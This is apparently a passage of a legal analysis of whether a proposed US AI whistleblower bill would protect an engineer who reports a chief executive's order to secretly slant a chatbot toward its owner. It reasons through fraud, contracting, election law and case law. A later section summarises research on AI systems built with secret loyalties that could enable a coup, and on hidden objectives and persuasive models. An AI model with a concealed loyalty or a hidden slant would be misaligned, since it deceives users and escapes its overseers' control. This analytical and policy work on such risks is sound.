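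Prosecutors have a better argument if the users are paying subscribers. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), a contractor won painting work by falsely promising to use a disadvantaged supplier. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions even though the contractor may not have meant to cause any financial loss. If the company sold subscriptions by promising an impartial chatbot, it could have committed fraud even if the product otherwise worked well. But the promise would have to be false, material and part of a plan to get subscribers' money. A company that sold subscriptions honestly, and later slanted the model to please its owner, would have a good defence.

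A second version of the argument concerns the owner's other businesses. If the chief executive wanted the chatbot to give users false information so that they would buy the owner's products, the scheme would be a direct attempt to get users' money. But the actual order is to play down criticism, and an answer that gives faults less emphasis isn't necessarily false. An order to deny a known safety defect would be far riskier for the company.

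The engineer could not rely on another form of wire fraud, which covers schemes to deprive others of "honest services". The Supreme Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks in Skilling v. United States (2010), and the chief executive in her case has taken neither. Wire fraud is therefore speculative on her facts, but it would be plausible if the company lied about neutrality to make sales.

### Sales to the government

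In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that tells federal agencies not to buy language models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas. The order applies to the agencies and reaches companies only through their government contracts, so a company with no government customers cannot breach it.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applies those duties by requiring agencies to put two principles into new contracts for language models. One is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and objectivity, and the other is ideological neutrality. The guidance does not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies have begun passing the requirement on to their purchasing staff, as the Department of Energy (2026) did in a letter that May.

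The neutrality principle does not cover an owner-favouring slant well. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* quotes the principle as forbidding developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them. Praise for a businessman is partisan only if he is a political figure or the model also promotes his politics. The truth-seeking principle fits better, because a model that plays down well-founded criticism is not objective.

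According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, a coalition of civil society groups warned OMB that buying Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would violate the July 2025 presidential order. The warning was about an agency's purchase and did not establish that xAI had broken any law.

The engineer would probably need the False Claims Act to show that a breach of these terms violates federal law. The Act requires that the company made a false claim for payment, that it acted knowingly, and that the falsehood was material to the decision to pay. An invoice can be false because of what it leaves out. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), the Supreme Court held that a company may be liable if it bills for specific goods or services while hiding its failure to meet an important requirement.

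The concealment could help her more here than the slant. According to another Lawfare article, agencies must request model documentation, among other things, from vendors, and for some uses they may also request system prompts and bias test results. If the chief executive's instruction led the company to give an agency documentation that hid the change, the engineer could point to a specific misleading document. Crowell & Moring reports that agencies should identify which transparency requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", which would help her show that the omission mattered.

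That label would not decide the case, because under Escobar a court looks at how the government behaves. If an agency knew about the slant and kept paying, the company could argue that neutrality was never important to the agency. Unclear contract terms would also help the company. EPIC, a privacy group, objected to a draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, partly because it left "ideological neutrality" undefined. The clause would have let the government end a contract over a breach, but a company can lose a contract without violating federal law.

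A False Claims Act violation is a strong possibility if the company sold the slanted model to an agency under these terms and misled the agency about it. An employee who reported this would depend less on the AI bill, because the False Claims Act itself protects against retaliation. Gitau and colleagues point to another existing law that protects federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing.

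### A slant that helps a candidate

Campaign finance law could apply if the chief executive ordered that the model be made to help a candidate for federal office. Corporations may not contribute to such candidates, and a contribution can be anything of value, including a service. If a campaign asked the company to make its chatbot praise the candidate and the company agreed, the engineer could argue that the company had made an illegal contribution. Campaigns pay for advertisements, so promotion by a widely used chatbot could be worth a great deal to them.

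If the company acted alone, her case would be much weaker. Since Citizens United v. FEC (2010), corporations have been free to spend on elections independently of the candidates. They must report some of this spending, but the rules mostly concern messages that clearly urge people to vote for or against someone. A chatbot that describes a candidate's record favorably usually doesn't do that.

The company could also rely on the press exemption, which excludes news stories, commentary and editorials from the legal definition of campaign spending. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has extended the exemption to some online publications. It is unsettled whether it also covers a chatbot, because a chatbot writes for one user at a time and doesn't publish an issue or an editorial. The company would argue that its chatbot gives people news and comment, as a newspaper does. The exemption does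 not normally apply if a candidate owns or controls the outlet, so the company would have a weaker argument if its owner were running for office.

The FEC has been reluctant to treat technology companies' decisions about content as contributions. In 2021 it dismissed a Republican complaint that Twitter had illegally helped Joe Biden's campaign by restricting links to a newspaper story about his son, accepting that Twitter had a commercial reason for the restriction. A written order to make a model favour a candidate would be much better evidence of a political purpose than anything in that case. Even so, the First Amendment protects political speech especially strongly, and a court would hesitate to punish a company for opinions it could legally publish under its own name. A secret arrangement with a campaign is therefore a plausible violation and a slant the company chose alone is a speculative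 one, but the engineer's case involves neither.

### Broken promises and state law

Breaking a promise, including a published principle about honesty, does not in itself violate federal law. If the company assured a newspaper group in a contract that its chatbot was neutral, the group could sue over the order, but state law usually governs contract disputes between private companies. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so ignoring it would not in itself break federal law.

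Such promises can still be useful evidence. The FTC has long brought deception cases against companies that broke their published privacy policies, and a published promise of neutrality could support the same kind of case. The engineer would be reporting that the company misled consumers who read or heard about the promise. Reporting only that the chief executive had ignored company policy would be much riskier. The same reasoning applies to a public commitment under the White House accord, if the commitment is specific enough for consumers to rely on and the company breaks it.

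This limb does not cover violations of state law. Gitau and colleagues, who propose adding state AI laws to it, give the example of a researcher who reports that her employer has broken California's rules on safety frameworks for advanced AI. The federal bill would not protect that report unless the same conduct also broke a federal law or fell under the danger limb. They note that California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have enacted or are considering laws on AI safety, disclosure or discrimination, and that Congress has not kept pace.

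The gap may matter less for a hidden loyalty than for a safety rule. Most states have consumer protection laws that resemble section 5, so conduct that is deceptive under state law will often be deceptive under federal law too. The engineer would be safer if her report described what the company told its customers and what the chief executive ordered, rather than relying on a state statute alone.

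## Whether the order is a substantial and specific danger

The order is probably not a substantial and specific danger in the bill's sense. It would mislead people, but the engineer could not point to a threat to anyone's health or safety or to national security. She would have a better case if the owner's businesses sold something that can injure people, or if officials relied on the model for work that lives depend on. Even then, she would have to report a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, and those words fit an executive who ignores a danger better than one who creates it.

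The danger limb of the U.S. Senate bill still matters to her because it does not require anyone to have broken the law. It requires a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security.

### Where the phrase comes from

Congress first used "substantial and specific danger" in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, to protect federal civil servants. Lawyers usually associate the phrase with the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, now section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. The 1989 Act widened the earlier protections and made retaliation easier to prove, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains in *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*. Senator Carl Levin, who sponsored the Act, cited surveys in which the share of federal employees who kept quiet about wrongdoing for fear of reprisal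 rose from 20% in 1980 to 37% in 1983.

The civil service version, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, protects reports of a danger "to public health or safety". The AI bill also covers national security and adds the words "may pose".

Congress has used the phrase outside the civil service before. The 2009 economic stimulus law protected people whose employers received stimulus money and who reported such a danger connected with the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws*, they could also report an "abuse of authority". The 1989 Act lists abuse of authority too, along with gross mismanagement and gross waste of funds.

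The AI bill leaves all three out, and the omission of "abuse of authority" seriously weakens the engineer's case. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears civil servants' claims, defines the term to include an arbitrary use of power that brings personal gain to an official or to people he prefers. Applied to a chief executive instead of an official, that definition would fairly describe an order to make a chatbot flatter the company's owner. A civil servant who reported such an abuse would not need to show any danger, but the engineer does. The company can also argue that Congress took two items from a longer list and meant to drop the rest.

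### How courts apply the test

In 1978 a Senate committee gave two examples, which judges still quote, of what the new provision would and would not cover. It would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who complained in general terms that the agency was doing too little for the environment.

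The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, who ran the U.S. Park Police, which patrols federal parkland and monuments in and around Washington. In 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force was short of money and officers. The Interior Department removed her the following year, and she claimed retaliation. The Board rejected her claim because she was disagreeing with a policy on which reasonable people could differ.

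In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Board, found that the Board had used the wrong test. The majority held that a danger to the public can qualify even if it results from a deliberate policy. It considered how likely the harm was, when it might occur and what its consequences would be. Harm possible only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not count, and harm in the near future counts for much more than in the distant future. Likelihood and timing affect whether a danger is specific, while the consequences affect whether it is substantial.

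Two years later, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied these questions to Chambers's remark that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this remark because accidents are a serious danger, she had identified the place and the cause, and the harm had already happened. Her experience in public safety also made her belief reasonable.

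The judges found that the law did not protect the US Park Police chief's disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more in the next year's budget, although she argued that the lack of money had caused the shortage of officers. In January 2011 the Board ordered the department to reinstate her and pay interest on the money it owed her, according to JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011).

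Richard Herman's disclosure failed the test. He was the chief psychologist at a federal prison camp in Florida that had no suicide watch room and relied on an informal agreement to use one at a nearby military hospital. He urged the associate warden to put the agreement in writing or create a room at the camp. Officials later moved him to another prison, and he claimed they were punishing him for this and another disclosure.

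In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Federal Circuit found no substantial and specific danger. The prison camp could already use the hospital's room for suicide watch and had not put an inmate on watch for at least three years. Herman could only speculate about what might happen if someone "dropped the ball". His claim failed because suicide, though a very grave harm, was too unlikely.

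Later claims have failed too. In 2017 the Federal Circuit rejected a claim about the government's declining ability to detect nuclear explosions in space, because the employee had shown only that harm was possible at some undefined time. Ruth Etzel, a paediatrician who had run the EPA's children's health office, lost *Etzel v. EPA* (2024) in the same court. She had publicly criticised the agency's plan to reduce lead in drinking water as inadequate, as Rodriguez (2024) reports in *EPA Doctor Not A Whistleblower For Slamming Lead Plan*. Lead in drinking water is a public health matter, so a serious subject isn't enough to earn protection.

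Successful claims tend to be concrete. The 2010 *Chambers* opinion mentions a designer of body armour who warned that real mines were far more powerful than those he had been told to design for, and an Air Force employee who reported that sandblasting had made him cough up blood.

Neither man had to show a catastrophe, which Sayidali and colleagues count as an advantage of the federal test. They contrast it with California's SB 53, which protects safety disclosures only if the risk reaches more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But the federal test may require more detail than a worried engineer has.

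Federal Circuit decisions would not bind the Labor Department or the district courts that would hear cases under the AI bill. They would still be the obvious guide to what "substantial and specific danger" means, because courts usually presume that Congress wants a borrowed phrase to keep the meaning judges have given it.

### The order under the test

Timing is the easiest point for the engineer to make, because users would start getting slanted answers as soon as the company released the altered model. Likelihood depends on which harm she means. Some users would almost certainly read flattering descriptions of the owner, but it is much less certain that any of them would suffer for it. The nature of the harm is her hardest point, because thinking too highly of the owner does not harm a user's health or safety.

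The order also covers the owner's other businesses, so the answer depends partly on what they sell. Suppose one of them makes portable heaters that have caused several house fires. A user asks whether it is safe to leave the heater on overnight, and the chatbot leaves out the fires because the company trained it to play down criticism. The engineer could then name a product, a likely injury and the way the order contributes to it, much as Chambers could with the parkway. Her case would be stronger if she had seen test answers that omitted the fires. If the owner's other businesses are a newspaper and a hotel chain, she has nothing comparable to report.

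A chatbot that hides a heater's fire risk from people who ask about it makes fires more likely, though the company might reply that the danger comes from the heater and not from AI. The judges in *Chambers* similarly accepted that fewer patrols had contributed to car accidents, although the department's staffing decisions did not directly cause them.

The company could also argue that how it tunes its model is a business choice the employee simply disagrees with. The 2008 *Chambers* decision is a good answer to that, because the test is whether the choice creates a danger. Civil service law now excludes complaints about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes the complaint shows one of the listed wrongs. The AI bill has no such exclusion, so the engineer is in a slightly better position on this point than a civil servant.

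The words "may pose" could also help her. She could argue that Congress wanted to cover dangers that AI might create as well as those it has already created, which would make sense for a fast-changing technology. A court could answer that a danger is always something that may happen, so the words add little. They might decide a close case, but the danger must be "specific" under either reading, so a report that doesn't identify who could be hurt or how would still fail.

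### Harms that the bill does not list

Many of the harms a hidden loyalty can cause do not threaten public safety, public health or national security. A user who buys a worse phone because the chatbot hid the phone's faults loses money, as does a small firm whose customers the model steers to the owner's company. Consumer protection law may treat these as serious wrongs, but the danger limb does not list financial loss.

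Political manipulation is not listed either. If the owner ran for office and the chatbot quietly praised his record, voters would have good reason to be angry, but it would be a stretch to say that their safety was at risk. The bill also leaves out concentration of power. The engineer could argue that a society is less safe when one man shapes what millions believe. But judges have mostly applied the phrase "substantial and specific danger" to physical dangers such as accidents, toxic dust and weapons, and they would probably see this as a political argument.

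National security is the most flexible item on the list because the bill does not define it. In the Classified Information Procedures Act, which governs the use of classified information in criminal cases, Congress defined it as the country's defence and foreign relations. A businessman's wish for good publicity concerns neither. Some officials also use the term for election security, but they usually mean protecting voting systems from attack. The argument that the order endangers national security would be much stronger if the armed forces used the model or a foreign state benefited from the slant.

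### Whether a slanted model changes minds

The size of the harm depends partly on whether biased models influence the people who use them, and experiments suggest that they do. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers then answered a survey about their own views. Both the posts and the survey answers moved towards the assistant's side.

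Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with politics in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. About 300 Democrats and Republicans chatted with a model that leaned left, leaned right or had no added bias. They gave their opinions on little-known political issues and divided a city's budget. People tended to move towards the model's position, even when it conflicted with their own party's.

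These experiments resemble the engineer's case because the models were not openly campaigning for anything. But the researchers measured opinions right after a short exchange, so the effect may fade. Fisher's participants also had few settled views on obscure issues, while many people already have a firm opinion of a famous businessman. Neither experiment tested praise for the model's owner.

Developers can make models much more persuasive by training them for it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make the models less accurate. The chief executive wants the slant added during post-training too. But training a model to praise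 its owner is milder than training it to persuade people, so the engineer could not assume an effect that large.

Hackenburg and others followed this in June 2026 with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems out-argued champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of influence than survey answers.

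This research would help the engineer show that the order is likely to affect people. It would not help her much to show that the effect is dangerous, because it measured opinions, choices about an imaginary budget, and donations. Even if she proved that the slant would change a million people's opinions of the owner, she would not have shown that anyone was in danger.

### The best case for coverage

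The engineer's strongest argument would depend on where people use the model. Suppose hospitals use it to compare equipment, or a power company uses it to summarise safety reports, and one of the owner's businesses is a supplier. A model that plays down the supplier's failures could lead a hospital to buy a faulty ventilator. The staff would not know to correct for the slant because the company had hidden it. If the engineer knew that hospitals were using the model this way, she could describe a danger to patients at least as specific as the danger of having too few officers on a parkway.

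A very large audience would strengthen her argument but would not be enough on its own. If a chatbot with 50 million users misled only one in a thousand about a dangerous product, it would mislead 50,000 people. That number matters for the heater because each misled user faces a risk of fire. If the misunderstanding were harmless, misleading 50,000 people would not create a danger to public safety.

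She could also argue that the order shows the company is willing and able to give its model a secret allegiance, which is worse than the slant itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that a leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. If AI systems did their work and were secretly loyal to him, he would no longer need people to cooperate.

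Davidson and his co-authors write that the head of an AI company could build such a loyalty into a model. The loyalty could then pass to later models as AI systems did more of the work of developing their successors. Governments might unknowingly deploy the disloyal systems in their armed forces. Davidson and his co-authors do not think every system would have to be loyal for a coup to succeed, since small forces have carried out successful coups when others did not step in.

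A secret loyalty of that kind would be a grave danger to national security on almost any definition. But the chief executive in this case asked for praise, not obedience. The order does not require the model to act on the owner's behalf, resist correction or hide its actions. Turning praise into obedience would take further orders and further training.

There are also reasons to doubt that events would move as Davidson and his co-authors fear. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which was not a reply to them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread slowly through high-stakes work, because organisations and regulators are cautious where mistakes could do serious harm and because people can choose to keep control. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, armies would have years to test a system before depending on it.

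Davidson and his co-authors could respond that a hidden loyalty is designed to go undetected in testing. The experiment on hidden objectives described earlier gives some support to both sides, since only the teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found its concealed aim. Much would depend on how much access the armed forces demanded from the company.

A court would not have to decide who is right about coups, because the danger the engineer reported would arise only if the company went on to train a more serious loyalty, the government adopted the model for sensitive work and nobody discovered the problem in time. That is close to the harm under "speculative or improbable conditions" that the Federal Circuit excludes.

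### The best case against coverage

The company would argue that the engineer can't identify a victim, place or date, that each user would lose very little, and that any user who cared could look up the owner elsewhere. In 2008 Judge Haldane Mayer, who dissented in part in *Chambers*, called Chambers's concerns about unnamed criminals "patently unspecific", and the company would say the same about unnamed users. It would compare the engineer to the EPA employee with a general complaint, while she would compare herself to the nuclear engineer who reports a faulty cooling system.

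Like the nuclear engineer, the whistleblower knows which component is wrong, who ordered the change and how it works, while the EPA employee in the example has only a view about policy. But both the misconduct and the danger must be specific. A failed cooling system can release radiation, whereas a chatbot that flatters the chief executive is doing what he wants, and the worst foreseeable result is that people have a false impression of him.

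On these facts, the company therefore has the better argument. That would change if she could connect the slant to a dangerous product or a specific safety-critical use, and she would be wise to include that connection in her report. Chambers lost protection for her budget figures because the figures themselves did not disclose any danger, even though she could explain how the shortage of money had led to one.

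### Whether the company "failed to respond"

Even if the engineer reports a substantial danger, such as the hidden fire risk, the company could argue that the chief executive did not fail to respond to it. A response normally comes after the thing it responds to. A company that learns its model gives dangerous medical advice and does nothing has failed to respond. But when the chief executive orders the slant, he creates the danger, and before that there was nothing to respond to. Congress could have covered anyone who "causes" a danger, but it did not.

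The engineer could answer that anyone who knows what the order will do and leaves it in force is failing to respond to the danger, just as someone who starts a fire and walks away has failed to deal with it. The company's reading would also have the strange result that the bill would protect an employee who reported a careless company, but not one who reported a company that had created the same danger on purpose.

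Other parts of the text favour her. The bill covers "any" failure and does not specify whose, so she could point to a failure by the board, the lawyers or the safety team if they knew about the order and let it stand. The bill also lets workers report to a colleague with authority to "terminate the misconduct", which suggests it is meant to cover active wrongdoing as well as neglect. This support is modest, because the wording also applies to the federal-law limb. A court would still probably accept her reading, because the alternative would reward deliberate wrongdoing.

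The timing of her report could still weaken her case. If she went to an agency an hour after the chief executive gave the order, the company could say that nobody had yet had a chance to respond. That argument would be much weaker if she had told a supervisor about the fires and the company had released the model anyway. The instruction to keep the change out of the documentation would also help her, because hiding a danger from the people it affects is hard to describe as an appropriate response.

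The word "appropriately" creates a separate problem. Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, an advocacy group, argued in July 2026 that the term has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and no settled meaning. They think a worker would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, which no comparable statute requires. They also warn that a company could defend itself by pointing to any step it had taken, however cosmetic. In the heater example, it might cite an internal review or a line on the screen warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. Gitau and colleagues expect that courts would take years to settle what counts as an appropriate response.

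The phrase may have a sensible purpose. Without it, the bill would protect reports about dangers that a company had already found and was fixing competently, and legislators may have wanted to protect only reports of misconduct. Gitau and colleagues accept that it may have been added without harmful intent. But protecting reports about dangers already being fixed would do companies little harm, since the bill covers only disclosures to the government and within the company. An agency that received one could confirm that the problem was under control.

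The bill's wording also weakens the objection about the double burden. It protects a report of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, and that standard covers the company's response as well as the danger. The engineer would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. It should be enough that a reasonable person with the facts available to her would have thought so. If the company had begun a serious review without telling her, that alone would not remove her report's protection.

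This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Employees often don't know what their company is doing about a danger, particularly if it restricts information to a few people. A worker who doesn't know about the response may struggle to show that she reasonably thought it inadequate. A company could exploit this by telling its staff early on that it was investigating. Anyone who reported the danger after that would need a reason to think the investigation was a sham or too slow.

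This part of the test is the smaller obstacle for the engineer. She knows what the chief executive ordered and that he wanted it hidden, which is more than most employees would know about their company's response. Even if Congress deleted the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, her report would still have to concern a danger to safety, health or national security, and praise for the owner is not such a danger.

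## What the employee must believe, do and prove

Even if the order fits one of the bill's definitions, the engineer must show that she is a covered worker, that her belief was reasonable, that she acted lawfully and that her report contributed to her dismissal. She should be able to show most of this. Her claim is most likely to fail because she missed the filing deadline, which appears to be only 90 days, or because she was dismissed for refusing to carry out the order, which the bill does not expressly protect.

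### Who counts as a worker and an employer

Because the U.S. Senate bill covers former workers, the engineer would be protected even if she had resigned over the order and reported it a month later. Courts have had to decide whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, also covers former workers. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* lists a 2015 case, Kshetrapal v. Dish Network, in which a federal court in New York held that the Act protected a former employee for what he did after leaving.

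The bill forbids retaliation only by an "employer", meaning someone who pays the worker for work. The company would breach the bill if it blacklisted the engineer by warning other developers about her. A developer that acted on the warning by refusing to hire her probably would not breach it, because it has never paid her.

The same condition affects people who test models from outside. Some developers let independent organisations examine a model before release, and Gitau and colleagues note that these partnerships are often unpaid. If a researcher at one of these organisations reports the slant to the FTC, the bill would bar her own organisation from firing her for it, because it pays her and the bill covers reports of misconduct by companies other than her employer. But the developer could cut off her access to the model or end the partnership, because it doesn't pay her. A tester who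 works directly for the developer as a paid contractor would not have this problem.

The engineer might also want to sue the chief executive personally. The bill's definition of an employer includes "any officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, agent", which suggests that she could. But the definition also has a payment condition, and the company, not the chief executive, pays her salary. She could answer that officers almost never pay staff with their own money, so the word "officer" would mean very little if that condition applied strictly.

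Sarbanes-Oxley is clearer about officers' liability, because it forbids a company's officers to retaliate whether or not they pay the worker. In the case behind the Ninth Circuit's *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019), a jury found both the company and its chief executive liable for firing the company's general counsel. The AI bill leaves open whether officers can be liable, though this matters less if the company can pay the engineer everything she is owed.

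### What she must believe

The bill uses the same "reasonably believes" standard as Sarbanes-Oxley. The leading explanation of that standard is *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011), a decision of the Administrative Review Board, which decides whistleblower appeals on behalf of the Secretary of Labor. Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse at a company that tested drugs, noticed that patients' charts lacked the times of certain tests. According to her complaint, a colleague filled the gaps with the time at which Neuschafer raised the problem. She and a manager, Kathy Sylvester, reported this as false data. The company fired them both, telling Sylvester that she was not a team player and Neuschafer that her personality did not fit in.

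An administrative law judge threw out their claims, partly because they had not reported an actual violation of the fraud laws that Sarbanes-Oxley lists. The Board reversed the decision. It held that an employee must sincerely believe the conduct is a violation, and that the belief must be reasonable for someone with the same training and experience who knows the same facts. The employee doesn't have to be right or explain her legal reasoning to the person who receives the report.

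The Board also held that an employee may report a violation that has not happened yet if she reasonably believes that it is likely. This would help the engineer if she reported the order before the company released the altered model. An order from the chief executive is good evidence that the change is coming. If the company argued that she had reported only a plan, the decision would be a good answer, because Sarbanes-Oxley also contains the word "constitutes".

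The employee could fail the sincerity requirement if she thought at the time only that the order was dishonest, and a lawyer suggested months later that it might deceive consumers under the FTC Act. The company could then argue that she never believed she was reporting a violation. A message she wrote at the time saying that customers would be misled into buying the owner's products would be a good answer, even if it did not mention any statute.

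The bill's wording may give the engineer another way around this problem. It protects information about "an AI security vulnerability or AI violation, or any conduct" that the worker reasonably believes is one. Sarbanes-Oxley has only the reasonable-belief part. Read literally, the bill also protects the engineer if the order actually is a violation, whatever she believed. She would then have to prove the violation, which is much harder than proving a reasonable belief.

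The employee's motives should not matter, as long as her belief is sincere. Fisher Phillips told employers that the bill would not protect bad-faith or intentionally false disclosures. That is right about a report the employee knows to be false, but the bill does not require her to report out of public spirit. An engineer who dislikes the owner and is glad to cause him trouble can still reasonably believe that he is deceiving people.

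### Being wrong about the law

Most whistleblowers who make a mistake are wrong about the facts. The engineer, however, may know exactly what the chief executive ordered and be wrong only about whether it is illegal, because no statute clearly addresses hidden loyalties and no court is known to have ruled on one.

The bill should protect a worker who makes a reasonable mistake about the law, because the worker must believe that the conduct is a violation, which is partly a legal judgment. The Board added that a worker's education and sophistication are relevant, so a court should expect less legal knowledge from an engineer than from a company lawyer.

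The engineer could still lose, though, if her mistake contradicted settled law. Courts use a similar test when employees complain of discrimination, and in Harper v. Blockbuster (1998) the Eleventh Circuit refused to protect men who had protested a rule that banned long hair for male staff only. Every appeals court to consider such rules had upheld them, so the court thought the men could not reasonably have believed the rule was illegal.

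Her belief that the order deceives consumers does not contradict settled law, and the FTC's draft policy supports it. It would be hard to call an engineer unreasonable for agreeing with the agency that enforces the statute. Even if a court later rejected the FTC's theory, she would have had good reason for her belief when she made the report. Her case would be much weaker if she had believed that federal law requires every chatbot to be neutral, because no such law exists.

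A second kind of legal mistake is to report a real offence that is not on the statute's list. Sanford Wadler, Bio-Rad's general counsel, told the board's audit committee that he believed employees in China were paying bribes. Outside lawyers told the board they had found no evidence of this, and three days later the chief executive fired him. A jury awarded Wadler about $11 million. The Ninth Circuit overturned the Sarbanes-Oxley part of the verdict because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the anti-bribery statute was a "rule or regulation" of the SEC, but it held that a properly instructed jury could still find in his favour. The AI bill covers any federal law connected with AI, so the engineer's report is less likely to fall outside its list, though a report of a breach of state law or company policy would.

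Federal courts also disagree about how close an employee's belief must come to an actual offence. Some expect her to have had reason to believe that each element of the fraud she reported was present, while others require only that the conduct be of a kind that fraud laws cover. The Ninth Circuit is among the stricter courts, and it includes California, where much of the AI industry is based. The dispute arose under Sarbanes-Oxley, but courts would probably turn to the same decisions when interpreting the AI bill.

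Under the strict approach, it would matter which law the engineer had in mind. She could probably give a reason for believing that each element of deception under the FTC Act was present, but not that anyone aimed to get money or property, as wire fraud requires.

A trivial problem may not be enough even under the lenient approach. In the Eighth Circuit's *Beacom v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2016), an employee believed that Oracle was defrauding investors by missing its sales projections. The court adopted the *Sylvester* standard but ruled against him because shortfalls of no more than $10 million were minor for a company with billions in annual revenue. The AI company could similarly argue that nobody could reasonably think a few kind words about its owner would affect what consumers buy. That argument would be weak if the model also hid faults in the owner's products.

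### Acting lawfully

The bill protects only a "lawful act". Describing the order to an agency would normally be lawful, and so would handing over a message the chief executive sent her. Breaking into his email account to find more evidence would not be. Copying the model's weights to prove they contain the slant would be very risky, because the weights are among the company's most valuable secrets and she could usually explain the problem without them.

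A 2016 federal trade secrets law gives her some help. It protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That fits a report of consumer deception, but it fits less well if she is relying on the bill's protection for reporting dangers and does not suspect that anyone has broken the law.

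The company might argue that her report was unlawful because she had signed a confidentiality agreement. That argument should fail because the bill bans waivers. Without that ban, a company could remove the protection by making its staff promise to keep quiet.

Besides reporting, the bill protects employees who initiate, testify in or assist with an investigation by an agency, the Justice Department or Congress. It does not list refusing an order. This could be the most important omission for many employees, because the people most likely to see such an order are those who have to carry it out.

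Suppose the engineer is told to carry out the chief executive's instruction, and she tells her manager, "I won't do this, because it deceives our customers." The bill protects the second half of her sentence because it gives a supervisor information about a possible violation. The first half is a refusal to work, and the company would say that it fired her for refusing and would have fired any engineer who turned down an assignment.

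She could point to aviation law. The airline statute whose procedures the bill borrows does not mention refusals either, as the Teamsters' *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* acknowledges. But the Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter* describes a case in which the Administrative Review Board protected a worker who refused to fly an aircraft with a faulty door mechanism. The Board found that the worker's concerns remained reasonable even after the airline tried to persuade the worker that the plane was safe.

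This helps her only a little, because the AI bill borrows the airline statute's procedures and burdens of proof but not its list of protected acts. Refusing and reporting are also more closely linked on an aircraft, where a pilot who thinks a plane is unsafe has to refuse or take off in it. An engineer can usually report the order and leave the work to someone else for a few days. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a right to refuse illegal orders, which suggests they do not think the bill contains one.

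The engineer would therefore be in a stronger position if she reported the order before refusing it, because the company would find it harder to claim that it dismissed her only for refusing. If she carried out the order and reported it afterwards, the bill would still protect her from retaliation, because it does not exclude people who took part in the misconduct. It would not protect her from any liability she had for the work, though the company and its chief executive would be much more obvious targets.

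### The 90-day trap

The engineer would have to complain to the Secretary of Labor before suing, and the complaint would go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The bill applies the "rules and procedures" of the airline statute, which gives a worker 90 days after the retaliation to file, according to the text reproduced in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*.

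The bill never mentions 90 days, and someone who read only the bill could easily think she had years to file. Its limits of six, three and ten years appear under the heading of district court actions. The bill also makes some exceptions to the airline procedures, but these concern who must receive notice of the complaint and what a successful worker can recover, not the time for filing.

OSHA has already read similar wording this way. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 uses the same airline procedures, and OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) gives whistleblowers 90 days to file a complaint. The engineer could argue that Congress would not have allowed years for a lawsuit that most people would lose the right to bring after three months. But the limits can work together, because she must start the process within the short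 one and can use the long ones to decide whether to leave it for a court.

The 90 days would run from the day the company told her about its decision, not from her last day at work. If it told her on 1 March that her job would end on 31 March, she would have to file by 30 May. OSHA may extend the time if a worker files with the wrong agency within the 90 days, but courts allow this only in limited circumstances, so the engineer could not safely assume that telling the FTC about her dismissal was enough.

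Filing a complaint is at least simple. Under the money-laundering rule, a worker can do so orally or in writing, in any language, and can have someone else file for her.

The time limits for suing are less clear than summaries suggest. The bill bars a lawsuit brought more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker learned, or should have learned, the important facts. It also bars any lawsuit after ten years. Gitau and colleagues summarise this as six years or three years, "whichever is later", up to a maximum of ten, but the bill does not contain the words "whichever is later".

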